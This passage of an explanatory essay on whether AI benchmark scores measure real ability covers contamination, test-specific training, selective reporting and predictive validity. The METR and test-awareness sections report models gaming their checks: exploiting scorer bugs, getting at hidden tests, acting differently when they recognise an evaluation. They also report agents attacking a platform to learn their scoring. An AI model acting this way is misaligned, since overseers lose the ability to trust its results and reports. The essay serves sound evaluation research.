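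Epoch AI describes its work as an early attempt and wants better ways to ensure that the scores it combines are comparable. A score from a generous harness or a faulty answer key enters the calculation like any other. The index also assumes that a single capability explains performance on every benchmark, but the evidence on reasoning and knowledge doesn't settle whether that is true. A model that improved greatly at coding and declined slightly at law would probably just move up the scale.

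The housing office would lose the most detail. Epoch publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, so a buyer can estimate how a model with an index of 150 should do on a particular mathematics test. A test outside the collection, such as the lawyers' 200 tenancy questions, has no curve until somebody runs enough of the indexed models on it.

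## Contamination and gaming: scores that rise without the ability

An index such as Epoch AI's treats a higher benchmark score as a sign of greater capability, but scores can rise for other reasons. Suppose a new version of the tenancy model gets 90% instead of 82%. Its developer may have taught it more law. But the 200 questions may instead have leaked into its training data, or the developer may have trained it on thousands of multiple-choice questions in the same style. The developer may have tested a dozen versions and published only the best result. Or the model may have found a way to get marks from the scoring script without answering the questions.

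Researchers often discuss such problems under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. In the better-known version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from French colonial Hanoi, where a programme to exterminate rats paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, which would supply more tails.

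David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional form, the measure is only partly correlated with the goal, so the top scorers are usually less outstanding than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, the correlation holds over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the system far outside it. In the causal form, the measure doesn't cause the goal, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, legal skill leads to high marks, but giving a model the answer key raises its marks without improving its skill. In the adversarial form, somebody with a different aim exploits the measure, as the rat catchers did.

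| Why the score rises | Does it need intent? | Most likely form of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| Test items leak into the training data | No, collecting web pages is enough | Causal |
| Training imitates the test's format or questions | Usually, though similar questions also get in by accident | Causal or extremal |
| The developer tests many versions and reports the best | Somebody has to choose, but need not mean to mislead | Regressional |
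| The model exploits the scorer | Not on the developer's part | Adversarial |

The last column is only a guide. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a symptom alone does not identify the form, because each form needs evidence of its own mechanism. A developer who knowingly trains on leaked questions is also an adversary, but the score may look the same as if the developer had trained on them by accident.

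### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model can really answer 60% of the questions on a test, but 30% of the questions were in its training data and it gets every one of those right. It still answers 60% of the others, so its score is

$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.72$$

If a model answers every leaked question correctly, its score is $c + (1-c)a$, where $a$ is its true success rate and $c$ is the share of leaked questions. This is too high by $c(1-a)$, so weaker models gain more. A leak of 30% of the questions would add only 3 points to the score of a model whose true rate was 90%, but it would raise a 60% model to 72%, above a rival that scored 70% without any leaks.

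An evaluator who knew which questions had leaked could leave them out and recover the 60%, provided the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to find some of them in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Base models normally write more questions in the same style, but some of these models wrote out real test questions that were not in the prompt, with the correct answers.

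On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems together with their official solutions. One problem even kept the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | Ordinary average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
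|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is harsh. It would give the model in the invented example 42%, although that model's true rate is 60%. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, ERNIE's score drops from 91% to 17% because 80% of the items leaked. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 86% of the remaining items right. The model may be good at school mathematics, or it may have seen most of those items too. Finding out which would require new questions.

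The method can also raise false alarms. All four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence of a pair can often produce the other without having been trained on it, so the researchers don't count these matches as evidence of a leak.

### Looking for leaks in the text

Developers usually search their training data for passages that overlap with test items. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. These searches can flag harmless text, since a question that quotes a section of the Housing Act will match every website that quotes it. Outsiders can rarely run the search, because few companies publish their training data.

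Overlap searches also miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, whose developers publish their data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", meaning training examples that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model how to solve it. For each item, they had AI models judge which of the closest matches were real duplicates. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter that they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

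Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they didn't check more distant matches. But false positives could make the figures too high. In a hand-checked sample, the first AI judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, even a 1% error rate would give nearly two-thirds of the problems at least one false duplicate. A second judge rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the mistakes. Without relying on a judge, the researchers also found that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo's training sets, although Olmo's developers had filtered their data. The developers have since fixed the error.

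Researchers without access to a model's training data can look for signs of contamination in the model itself, for example by checking whether it predicts the text of test questions unusually well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten such methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. Several detected the contamination fairly well at first, but after some kinds of further training many performed close to chance, even though the models kept their inflated scores.

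Another test for contamination hides one of the answer options and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 filled in the missing option much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still succeeded on some of the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. If the three visible options are 10, 20 and 30 days, a model may guess 40 without having seen the question before.

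Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that evaluators should report "no contamination detected" as a result about one method and the access it had, because it doesn't establish that the training data was clean.

### Rewritten, dated and fresh questions

Evaluators can also look for the effect of a leak instead of the leaked text, for example by slightly changing a familiar question. A model that can calculate a notice period should still answer correctly when the tenant moves in on a different date, but one that has memorised the original answer may not.

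*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares logical errors on original and altered GSM8K questions. The gap was 6% for Gemma 2 2B, 4% for Mistral 7B and about 1% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini did slightly better on the altered questions, which suggests that differences of a couple of points may have nothing to do with memorization. Altering a question can also make it harder, and the resulting drop in score looks like contamination. A model trained on many reworded versions of the leaked questions may still do well on the altered ones.

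Date splits compare a model's scores on questions that appeared before its training data ended with its scores on later ones. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests that the model had seen the earlier ones. But the later questions may be harder, or concern events the model has never read about. A date split can also miss a leak, because a "new" exam question may be an old one that the examiner reused.

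Some researchers instead compare models with different cut-off dates on the same questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses this as a further check on a test about company reports whose questions stayed private until publication. But models with later cut-offs are often better anyway. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes looking for an unusual rise on one benchmark after its release, relative to the models' results on another. This allows for general progress, though a developer's honest work on that subject could produce the same rise.

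The most convincing and most expensive method is to write a new test that matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Scale AI did this for GSM8K. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After more checks and some matching of answer sizes to those in GSM8K, they had 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

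They also tested whether the new problems were like the old ones. Nineteen people tried to spot the GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, and they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was probably no harder.

Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues think these models may have learned to reason well enough for leaks not to matter, or their developers may have filtered the data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. Phi-2 did 6%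 worse on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it, so its GSM8K score exaggerated an ability it did have.

With about 1,200 questions in each set, a gap of less than 3 points could easily be due to chance for a model that scores around 80%. A matched test can also miss a flaw that affects scores on both sets equally. If a developer trains a model on a large collection of imitation GSM8K problems, the model will improve on GSM1k too, because GSM1k's problems also imitate GSM8K's.

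### Training for the test

Some of this training makes a score more accurate. If the developer trains the tenancy model to answer with a letter instead of in words, its score may rise from 82% to 85%. The model has learned no new law, but 85% is a more accurate measure of the law it had already learned. Training becomes a problem when it helps with the benchmark and very little else.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates or reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles told as stories, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, including the one whose items the model had never seen. It didn't rise on TrueDetective, a related test of detective stories. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at the benchmark but not at the wider skill.

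TrueDetective is a weak comparison, though, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it and random guessing would give about 24%. A model scoring near chance may need to improve a lot before its score rises. But accuracy on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points even when the researchers mixed in reworded MuSR items at a rate of only 4 in 10,000, which is their estimate of how common such duplicates are in ordinary training data.

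Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an experiment with 89 programming tasks and slightly modified versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of its attempts at the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with training aimed too closely at the original tasks. But the modified tasks may also have been harder, and the comparison did not include a model known to have had no such training.

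### The best of 27

A developer can get a misleading score from an uncontaminated model by testing it several times and keeping the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations do. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

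Singh and colleagues collected records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also ran their own contests to identify unreleased models that appeared under false names. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The companies could publish the rating of the variant they preferred and never reveal the others. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released.

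Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each measured rating is the true one plus some random noise that follows a bell curve. The chance that a given variant's noise is below $z$ standard deviations is $\Phi(z)$, the area under the curve to the left of $z$. For the best of the 27 to be below $z$, all of them must be:

$$P(\text{best} < z) = \Phi(z)^{27}$$

At $z = 2$, $\Phi$ is 0.977, and $0.977^{27}$ is about 0.54, so there is a 46% chance that at least one variant scores more than two standard deviations too high. On average, the best variant's score is too high by almost exactly two standard deviations. This happens without anyone cheating on any question, and the people who choose the winner may sincerely believe that it is better.

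Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale on the live site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 20 points too high.

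Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the two ratings had overlapping margins and were therefore consistent. They were, but a developer who can keep the higher of two consistent ratings still benefits from the noise. Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. The study's simulations suggest a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants in one passage and roughly 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that finding a truly better variant is a good use of a benchmark, and that the inflation fades as people vote on the released model.

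Fresh votes reduce the bias, but only gradually if the site combines them with the old ones. With 3,000 votes before the choice and 2,000 after it, three-fifths of the original excess would remain, or about 7 of Arena's 11 points. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the excess immediately.

Arena denied that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues work mostly at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and at universities. They had asked the site to publish every result permanently and to limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time. In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, issued a policy that lets every provider test several variants and marks a rating as preliminary until it has enough new votes (LMArena, 2025). The company still shares the results of private tests only with the provider, so readers can't see how many variants failed to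 make the leaderboard.

Private testing also gives a company users' questions, which it can train on. In one of the study's experiments, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

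Developers can be just as selective about benchmarks they run themselves. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies report most of the scores for their own leading models, and that independent checks take weeks to months. If a company tries five harnesses and publishes one result, readers cannot correct for the other four. Requiring companies to state their method in advance or report every run would help more than reporting scores more precisely.

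### Eleven hours or 270

A model can also raise its score by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own timed software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some cases it obtained information about hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem.

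The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it should complete half the time, depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a figure if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes treats finding a bug in the test as if it were the skill the task was meant to measure. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far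 ahead of other leading models.

METR would have to fix the bugs and rerun the tasks to get a better estimate. Even then, cheating rates depend partly on the wording of the instructions, so another harness might produce a different rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

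This could happen even if OpenAI did not want a higher score, because training rewards a model for passing tests and exploiting the scorer is one way to pass. METR later investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found that the OpenAI agents responsible seemed to have acted mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

Buyers also benefit from knowing about this kind of cheating. If a housing office asks a coding agent to repair its booking system, an agent that makes the tests pass without fixing the fault would be worse than one that reports failure.

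### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, as many drivers do during a driving test, and this can make the result misleading even if the model never attacks the scorer.

Suppose a model gives a tenant's private details to a landlord in 1% of conversations when it takes the conversation for a test, and in 10% otherwise. It recognises nine tests out of ten, and never mistakes a real conversation for a test. The evaluator will then measure a rate of

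$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

while tenants experience 10%, and more test conversations would not close the gap. The same applies to a test of skill if the model does worse, or tries harder, when it recognises the test.

A result can still be valid if the model notices that it is in a test, because it might behave exactly as it always does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between two sources of suspicion. One is the task itself, for example when it involves an unusually high-stakes decision. If the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test may still represent real use fairly well. The other is something artificial about the test environment, such as an implausible file system. In that case, the model may behave differently once the clue is gone. The institute's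 researchers therefore collected records of real use to compare how often models suspect a test there and in evaluations.

This makes good results on safety tests harder to interpret as models improve. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since developers who notice obvious cheating would probably notice worse behaviour too. If a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to hide them.

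### What secret questions can and cannot protect

If the lawyers had never published their 200 tenancy questions, no developer could have copied them from the web. A held-out test set prevents this kind of leak and makes it harder to train for particular items or memorise the answer key. An evaluator can also keep half of a benchmark private and use that half to check the public one. *GIM* (2026) does this for 47 model configurations and finds that ability estimates from the two halves correlate at about 0.97, with no model doing visibly better on the public questions. Leaks are therefore not inevitable, at least in a fairly new benchmark.

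However, agreement between the halves can't rule out training for the test, since MuSR scores rose just as much on items the model had not seen. Keeping a test secret also doesn't prevent it from saturating, or prevent a model from exploiting the scorer or recognising that it is being tested.

Secret questions can also become less useful with use. To test a company's model, an evaluator often has to send the questions to the company's own computers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k. They believed that companies didn't usually train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case some did. Scores reveal information too, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out set as one way test information reaches a model. If the lawyers told a developer the score of each of 27 versions, the developer could pick the luckiest without seeing any questions. With 200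 questions and a true success rate of 80%, luck could raise the chosen version's score by up to about 5 or 6 points.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, hides its checking rules from the model during a task, but a developer may still have had access to them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that, by an AI judge's count, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned checking rules that weren't in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. In one task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices. Music textbooks give typical ranges, so general knowledge might explain part of this example, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models.

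Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions, as with FrontierMath. Outsiders did inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but they can't check whether a secret test of bias contains sentences as badly written as those in CrowS-Pairs. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. One risk is that such an organisation may also do business with the companies it grades, and readers would have to trust that it grades them fairly.

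The lawyers could reduce this drawback by publishing a sample of their questions and letting independent experts read the rest under a confidentiality agreement. NIST's blind tests are official held-out tests. GSM1k's creators promised to release all their problems by June 2025, or sooner if three open models from different families reached 95%. Delaying the release keeps the questions out of training data while the test is in use and lets critics check the results afterwards. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of items, for comparison over time, with new secret ones.

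The housing office could do something similar for less money. It could write 100 questions from its own closed cases, keep them off the web, and replace some after each round of bids. It should ask every bidder for one final version of its product and run the test once on each, without reporting scores along the way. No bidder could have practised on the questions, though with only 100 of them, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

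## Predictive validity and efficacy: whether scores help outside the test

Secret questions and one run per bidder would keep bidders from inflating their chatbots' scores, but the housing office still wouldn't know whether higher-scoring chatbots give tenants better advice. To find out, it could pilot ten of the chatbots for three months, have a lawyer check a sample of the advice from each, and compare each chatbot's number of mistakes with its score. This would measure predictive validity, how well scores predict results outside the test.

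Efficacy is whether using a score leads to better decisions. To measure it, a researcher could have some offices choose their chatbots by score and others choose in their usual way, then check whose tenants got better advice. A score can predict mistakes very well and still have no efficacy, for instance if every office buys the cheapest chatbot regardless of score, or would have picked the top scorer anyway because it is the best-known brand.

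*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes people assume they represent. It also warns against mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. A housing adviser who closes more cases in her first month with a chatbot may know less housing law after a year, so the result can depend on when researchers measure it.

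*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, but defines the term more narrowly, as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tested scenarios and their ranks on others. In the least demanding version, the other scenarios come from the same benchmark. A ranking that fails this check has a serious flaw, but one that passes may still predict nothing about performance outside the benchmark.

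### A test with nine false alarms

Suppose an agency screens 100 models for a dangerous ability that 10 of them have. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Cleared | 1 | 81 | 82 |

The test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones, but half of its alarms are false because there are nine times as many harmless models. The share of alarms that are false grows as the ability gets rarer. If only 10 models in 1,000 had it, a test with the same error rates would flag 9 of them and 99 harmless ones, so 92% of its alarms would be false.

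Whether this is good enough depends on what the agency does after an alarm. Suppose it examines each flagged model thoroughly, and the examination always gives the right answer. Suppose also that missing one dangerous model is as bad as having to do $M$ examinations, and ignore the resources the test itself uses.

| Policy | Examinations | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine no models | 0 | 10 | $10M$ |
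| Examine flagged models | 18 | 1 | $18 + M$ |
| Examine every model | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Using the test is cheaper than examining nothing if $M$ is more than 2, and cheaper than examining everything if $M$ is less than 82. If a missed model could do as much damage as 1,000 examinations would cost, the agency should examine all 100 models. The test would then have no efficacy, although it would forecast as well as before. The calculation also changes if the agency bans flagged models without examining them. Nine developers would each lose a harmless product, and the agency would never discover these mistakes.

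### Why correlations come out too low

Most benchmarks produce a score rather than a yes-or-no flag, so researchers usually express predictive validity as the correlation between scores and outcomes. For the screening test, the correlation between being flagged and being dangerous is about 0.62.

Random error in either measurement lowers a correlation, which statisticians call attenuation. Suppose the true correlation between chatbots' legal skill and the quality of their advice is 0.8. The tenancy test has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in its scores reflects real differences between chatbots and the rest is noise. The lawyer who checks the advice is less consistent, and her ratings have a reliability of 0.6. If the two kinds of noise are unrelated, they spread out the scores and the ratings without making them rise and fall together. A correlation divides the shared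 variation by the spread, so it shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{test}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{outcome}}} = 0.8\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.52$$

A researcher who knows both reliabilities can reverse the calculation and recover 0.8, the right figure for how closely skill and good advice are related. The housing office has to choose using noisy scores, so it should correct only for the lawyer's inconsistency, which gives $0.8\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.67. Both corrections assume that the errors are independent. If the same faulty software lowers a chatbot's test score and spoils its pilot, the observed correlation may be too high instead.

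Correlations also shrink when researchers compare only the best models, an effect known as range restriction. If the correlation across all models is 0.8, scores account for 64% of the variance in the outcome ($0.8^2$) and everything else for 36%. Now keep only the top models, and suppose their scores spread half as widely. Halving the spread divides the variance by four, so the scores contribute 16 units of variance while the other influences still contribute 36. The correlation among the top models is then

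$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{16+36}} \approx 0.55$$

If the scores spread only a quarter as widely, the correlation falls to about 0.32. On a saturated benchmark it can be close to zero, even if the test measures the right skill. A buyer choosing among the leading models should use the low figure, since it describes that choice. A very wide range of scores raises the correlation, because almost any two tests will rank a huge new model above a tiny old one.

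### Scores that forecast other scores

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans tested the predictive validity of commonsense benchmarks on 23 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models four popular multiple-choice tests and eight tasks that should also require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. Test scores correlated mainly with two of the tasks, one about people with false beliefs and the other, TRIP, about physical changes in a story. A model's rank differed by six places on average between a test and a task, and typically about one model was in the top three on both.

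The correlations may also have little to do with common sense. None remained statistically significant after Gevers and Daelemans controlled for the models' size, family and scores on three unrelated tests, though with only 23 models, this analysis could easily miss a real link. When the researchers instead forecast results for a family of models they had left out, the commonsense scores clearly improved the forecasts for the same two tasks.

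Repaired versions of the four tests, with items reworded or bad ones removed, did not improve the forecasts. Scores on the original WinoGrande correlated with scores on the false-belief task at 0.88, but scores on the reworded version correlated at only 0.35. Repairing a benchmark may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it won't necessarily make the scores more predictive.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu) examines four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as professional assignments or customer service at a bank. Zhu used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and kept the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of the leaderboard's main benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times.

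Zhu first ran a structural test of discriminant validity, checking whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. They did not, according to a rule fixed in advance. One factor dominated, and the second was weaker than one that chance alone can produce in a table of that size.

A predictive test gave a different result. Zhu forecast scores on each of twelve economic benchmarks from scores on the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance, and three separate factors drawn from them explained 80.8%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. However, the plain average did better than the factors when Zhu used forecasting methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

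The tests can disagree because a pattern too faint to stand out in 96 rows can still improve forecasts slightly. An agency that relied on the structural test might drop the economic benchmarks from its catalogue as redundant. The predictive test gives a reason to keep separate scores, but the reason isn't specific to the economic benchmarks. Three factors also forecast the other eight benchmarks better than the average did.

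Neither test involved any paid work. One operator ran all twelve benchmarks with one harness, and the eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks. The dominant factor also correlated closely with the models' release dates, so some of the forecasting success may only reflect general progress. That would not help a buyer compare two models from the same month.

### Virology questions and a real laboratory

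By mid-2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on some biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Zhang and colleagues gave biology tests to novices, some with access to models such as OpenAI's o3 and some with only the internet. On the virology test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%. Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

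In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same generation in a physical laboratory instead of on a screen. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed it.

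Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The model group had better partial results. Of its participants, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion, which is a fair reading of the best estimate, but the interval also includes a doubling.

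The participants also ran into problems that the written tests don't cover. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to notice such mistakes. Experts wrote the test questions, and they already knew which technical details to include.

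Strictly speaking, neither study measures predictive validity, because neither compares models with different scores. Participants could switch freely between several leading models. The laboratory trial instead tests the larger claim that models able to outscore experts can make novices capable. Higher-scoring models might still help more than lower-scoring ones, even if the average benefit is small.

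### Medical advice, with and without the public

Bean and others found a much wider gap in a trial of medical advice. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. The researchers then recruited 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that participants who worked through the scenarios with the same models identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These participants chose the right action, such as seeing a doctor, about 44% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

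The trial's control group could use any other resource, such as an ordinary internet search. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the people with chatbots did no better than this group. A health service that had adopted one of the chatbots because of its 94.9% score would therefore have gained nothing for patients like these. This is indirect evidence about efficacy, since the researchers did not compare services that choose by score with services that don't.

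*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that medical benchmarks skip the first stage of a consultation. Each test case is a finished summary, whereas a doctor has to draw the relevant facts out of the patient. Much of the diagnosis depends on that stage. In one classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

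The participants were acting out written scenarios. Real patients must decide for themselves which symptoms to mention, so they might do worse, though they might also take more care. Records of real use can help here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

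### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to measuring predictive validity, because it covers five models with different scores. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and merging one means accepting it. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

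Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 points below the models' scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

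The adjustment serves the same purpose as correcting a correlation for an unreliable outcome, but it is based on only 47 fixes. The 68% therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published intervals leave out. With that margin, a model with a 34% approval rate could have an adjusted rate anywhere from about 42% to 62%. The conclusion that passing the tests overstates acceptance is more secure than any estimate of the gap's exact size.

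Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code substantially weaker in quality, a difference the benchmark scores didn't reflect.

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests, so it also checked whether any valid fixes had failed. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since it found tests that correct solutions could fail. But when maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where a valid fix had failed the tests.

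METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a fix after a review. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. Even so, the gap may help explain why open-source developers in an earlier METR study, from 2025, worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

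### Newer models and better users

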